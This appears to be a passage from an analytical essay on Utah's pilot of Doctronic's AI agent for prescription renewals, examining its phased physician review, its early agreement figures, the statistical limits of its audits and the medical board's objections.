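The payments agent is hypothetical, but Utah is running a similar trial with real patients. Doctronic, a health technology company, has built an AI agent that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A licensed clinician normally has to authorise each renewal. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived the requirements that would have prevented the trial, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The state's agreement with Doctronic is therefore the main regulatory limit on what the agent may do without a doctor.

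A patient proves their identity and photographs a pill bottle or prescription label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, an electronic record of the medicines a patient has received, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the request to a physician. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 approved drugs contains no controlled substances.

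### Three phases without a pass mark

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed it in October 2025 for a 12-month term, although it is titled a draft. It divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
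|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the agent has issued the renewal |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The signed agreement lists measures for each phase but sets no number for any of them. In phase 1 they are the share of requests the agent approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy's system. Later phases add requests for a human physician, patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement does not define a wrong renewal or specify a rate of physician agreement that would allow, delay or reverse wider autonomy. Even a change in the approval rate is hard to interpret, because the rate could rise if the agent improved or if it became less careful. The office can cancel the pilot at any time and for any reason, which protects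 patients if officials notice a problem but does not help officials decide how bad a result would justify cancelling.

Utah has since written stricter rules for other companies. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes pilots in which an AI system recommends new treatment for a few conditions, such as mild acne. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. The company can apply for the next stage only after physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no "hard stops" across hundreds of cases. Hard stops are conditions that require the AI to block a request or call a physician. A serious adverse event returns every case to human review.

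Sources also differ on whether the 250 in Doctronic's first phase refers to patients or prescriptions. The signed agreement counts patients, as does *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported that doctors were reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the pilot was originally due to advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state changed the rule so that each medication group advances separately, after 250 prescriptions of its own and with the office's approval. The press figure therefore matches the current rule but not the signed agreement. The office's list of contract changes includes the new count and two drugs it removed, but no pass mark.

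### The first results

In May 2026, the state released results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives these figures:

| Agent's decision | Share of requests | Physicians' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | The first physician agreed with 91%; either the first or a second found 97% appropriate |
| Refer to a physician | 28% | 69% appropriate, 31% overly cautious |

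Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but does not give the number of cases, so nobody can calculate an upper bound. If there were 250 requests, the agent recommended 180 renewals, and the 3% that neither physician accepted would be about five, giving an upper bound of 5.8% on that rate. If there were 50 requests, neither physician accepted one of the 36 recommended renewals, and the upper bound would be 12.5%. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase 1.

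The physicians who reviewed these cases work with Doctronic, so the company supplied both the agent and its reviewers. The state has started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board, lists third-party validation of the reported data among the changes to the pilot.

Even with independent reviewers, these figures would measure disagreement rather than error. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, and some of those renewals may have been safe. The second physician reviewed only these disputed cases, so the second review could raise the rate, as it did from 91% to 97%, but could not lower it.

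A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The second physician disagreed with the first's objections to 6% of all renewals. If the second had read every case without knowing the first's opinion, and the two were equally strict, the second would also have objected to about 6% that the first had accepted. Both would then have approved only about 85% of the renewals and rejected 3%, so they would have agreed on 88%. This is close to the 91% agreement between the first physician and the agent, and it fits the claim in the state's slides that reviewers agree with the agent about as often as with each other.

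Doctronic's agent would fail the 95% standard in Utah's newer pilots if judged by the first physician's verdict but pass if judged by the combined one, so the state would have to decide in advance which verdict to use.

Both physicians also judged the renewals on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient does not mention new kidney disease and the agent does not discover it, the renewal may look correct to every reviewer. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts lacks the laboratory results, diagnoses and doctors' notes found in a full medical record. The memorandum argues that the pilot already excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. However, it names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the approved list, and proposes requiring current laboratory results before the agent renews three drugs that prevent blood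 clots.

The memo recommends encouraging patients to share their full records or have a free video appointment, without requiring either. One reason is that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude the people who would benefit most. This compromise is sensible for access, but it leaves the share of the agent's errors that reviewers catch unknown. Doctronic could estimate that share by obtaining full records for a random sample of consenting patients and having physicians who haven't seen the agent's decisions judge those renewals again. Patients who consent may differ from those who refuse, but the physicians would still find errors that the present review cannot.

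About three months after launch, the office's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that Doctronic, using a published scale, had rated none of its disagreements with physicians worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings are useful evidence of how severe the known disagreements were. But a physician approved every renewal during that period, so the absence of incidents reflects the combined performance of the agent and the physician. The office also cautioned that it was too early for firm conclusions.

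Doctronic cited stronger figures in its application for the pilot. In a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, the agent's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But high agreement in urgent care gives little reason to expect the same for renewals, where the patient may have been taking the drug for years and the main danger is that something has changed.

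The company may also change the agent in response to the results. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests the agent had been too cautious about. These were 31% of the 28% the agent referred, or almost 9% of all requests. If the new version approved all of them, they would make up about 11% of its renewals, and the old version's record of renewals would contain no cases like them. The agreement also allows continuous updates and does not require the company to freeze the agent or restart the count after a change.

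### What a clean record would show

The table shows what a record without errors would support in the best case, where reviewers catch every wrong renewal, each patient has one prescription, errors are independent and the agent does not change. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect (MDE), measured from an error rate of zero and counting a single wrong renewal as detection.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Error rate with an 80% chance of detection |
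|---|---|---|
| 12, in a small drug group | 22% | 13% |
| 250, at the end of phase 1 | 1.2% | 0.64% |
| 1,250, at the end of phase 2 | 0.24% | 0.13% |

At 1,000 renewals a month, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 12 wrong renewals, and a rate of 0.24% would mean two or three. Whether either is tolerable depends on the drug. Needlessly renewing an allergy tablet will usually do little harm, but continuing a blood thinner in a patient who has started to bleed could be fatal.

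The new rule for medication groups is an improvement. Under the old rule, a group that made up 5% of requests would have contributed about 12 of the first 250 prescriptions and then advanced with all the others, even though its own error rate could have been as high as 22%. Now the group has to reach 250 prescriptions by itself, which would take about five months at 1,000 renewals a month across all groups.

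How much a group's record shows about each drug in it depends on how the state draws the groups. The agreement's list of approved drugs puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban, a much stronger drug against blood clots. If the groups follow those classes, 238 renewals of aspirin and 12 of apixaban would be enough to qualify both. The upper bound would be 1.2% for the group but 22% for apixaban alone.

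Counting prescriptions instead of patients also overstates the strength of the evidence. Doctronic says many people return almost immediately to renew a second or third prescription. If the agent misses a patient's kidney disease, it may wrongly renew several of that patient's drugs. Suppose 250 prescriptions come from 125 patients with two each, and errors for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1.5, so the 250 prescriptions are equivalent to about 167 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1.2% to 1.8%.

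Phase 2 adds much more evidence if physicians review every case. The agreement and the state's later description of the pilot both require this, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase. A clean review of all 1,000 patients would give an upper bound of 0.3%, while a clean review of 100 would give 3%.

Some errors will also come to light after the review. A patient who receives a 90-day renewal may develop a problem in the third month, long after the physician approved the decision. Doctronic must report any harm it becomes aware of, but the agreement does not require it to contact patients to ask about harm. A follow-up period of at least 90 days after the last renewal, with a message to every patient, would make a clean record stronger evidence of safety.

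In phase 3, the audits become much less sensitive. A 5% audit of 1,000 monthly renewals covers 50 cases. By the formula used for the payments agent's audits, the chance that they include an error with a true rate of 0.2% is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^50 = 9.5%.

A 10% audit raises the chance of finding such an error within a month to 18%. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, physicians would have to review 1,151 cases, which would take 23 months with a 5% audit and almost a year with a 10% audit. At that error rate, the agent would issue about two wrong renewals a month in the meantime. The audits are better at detecting a large increase in errors. If the error rate rose to 3%, a 5% audit would have a 78% chance of including an error within a month.

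Physicians also analyse referred cases every quarter, and pharmacists can question any renewal. These checks could find errors sooner, but neither provides an error rate. The quarterly analysis covers cases the agent had already flagged as uncertain, and a pharmacist may not know about a change in the patient's health.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. It complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. It also argued that each renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. It warned that patients could otherwise stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

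That last kind of harm would be particularly hard to see in the pilot's data. Each 90-day renewal might look acceptable to a reviewer, even if a doctor who examined the patient would have changed the drug a year earlier. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, which reduces the risk but doesn't show how often the harm occurs.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), says that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still checking every renewal. It also says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase 2 begins and that the office can modify or cancel the pilot if the agent misses its safety benchmarks, but it gives no number for either standard.

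The state has the better argument against suspending the trial. If physicians check carefully, phase 1 adds little risk for patients, and stopping it would also stop the collection of evidence. But this argument does not apply to phases 2 and 3, when renewals reach the pharmacy before any physician has seen them. That was the American College of Physicians' main concern in a letter to the board, which objected to any proposal to let AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. For these later phases, the board and the college are asking for evidence that a promise of consistent safety cannot provide.

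The state also argues that the existing system harms patients. In its May memo, it cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and says that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. If the alternative to an AI renewal is no medicine, a higher error rate may be tolerable. But the national figure includes people who stop taking medicines for many reasons besides difficulty getting a renewal, and about three months into the pilot, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. To set a tolerable error rate on this basis, it would first need to compare patients who used the agent with similar patients who did not.

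As a result of the exchange, the office and the board formed a joint working group, and the memo proposed new safeguards for higher-risk drugs. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding and recent or planned procedures, and the case would go to a physician if any answer was worrying. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at around day 90. The state also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the approved list. For a group that may take months to reach 250 cases, these controls are likely to protect patients sooner than a larger count would.

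### What a declared detectable effect would have added

Before the pilot began, the office could have defined a wrong renewal, for example as one that an independent physician with the patient's full record would have refused because of a risk of serious harm. It could then have set a tolerable rate, such as 0.2%, or two wrong renewals a month at a volume of 1,000 renewals a month.

With 250 cases, phase 1 has an 80% chance of detecting an error rate of 0.64%, more than three times the tolerable rate of 0.2%. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.2% would have a 61% chance of completing the phase without an error. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% or more at 95% confidence takes 1,497 clean cases, so even the 1,250 patients in both phases combined would be slightly too few. Anyone could have calculated in October 2025 that phase 1 could justify, at most, a move to reviewing renewals promptly after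 issue, not to monthly sampling.

Different drugs would also have needed different declarations. The medical board might accept a detectable rate of 0.64% for an allergy tablet but object to it for apixaban. It could have raised that objection before anyone had results to defend, and the state could have responded by enlarging the sample or keeping physician approval for apixaban. Instead, the board asked for the trial to be suspended, and the state made a promise that nobody could check.

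Declaring a minimum detectable effect would also have made the published results easier to use. The state would have had to report the number of renewals in each drug group, the number of wrong renewals and the reviewers' catch rate to show whether the pilot had reached its planned sensitivity. Readers cannot tell from the 91% and 97% figures how far the agent is from qualifying for phase 2, or whether it has already failed.

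In the office's defence, Utah was the first state known to try this, and it had little evidence for choosing a tolerable error rate. A number chosen too early might have been arbitrary, and the state's programme is meant to learn what the rules should be. But calculating the error rate that 250 cases can detect requires only the planned number of cases and the rule for passing, so the office could have published it without deciding what rate was tolerable. The pilot's initial term ends in October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision by the office. The office could make the declaration a condition of that extension for each medication group still in phase 1.
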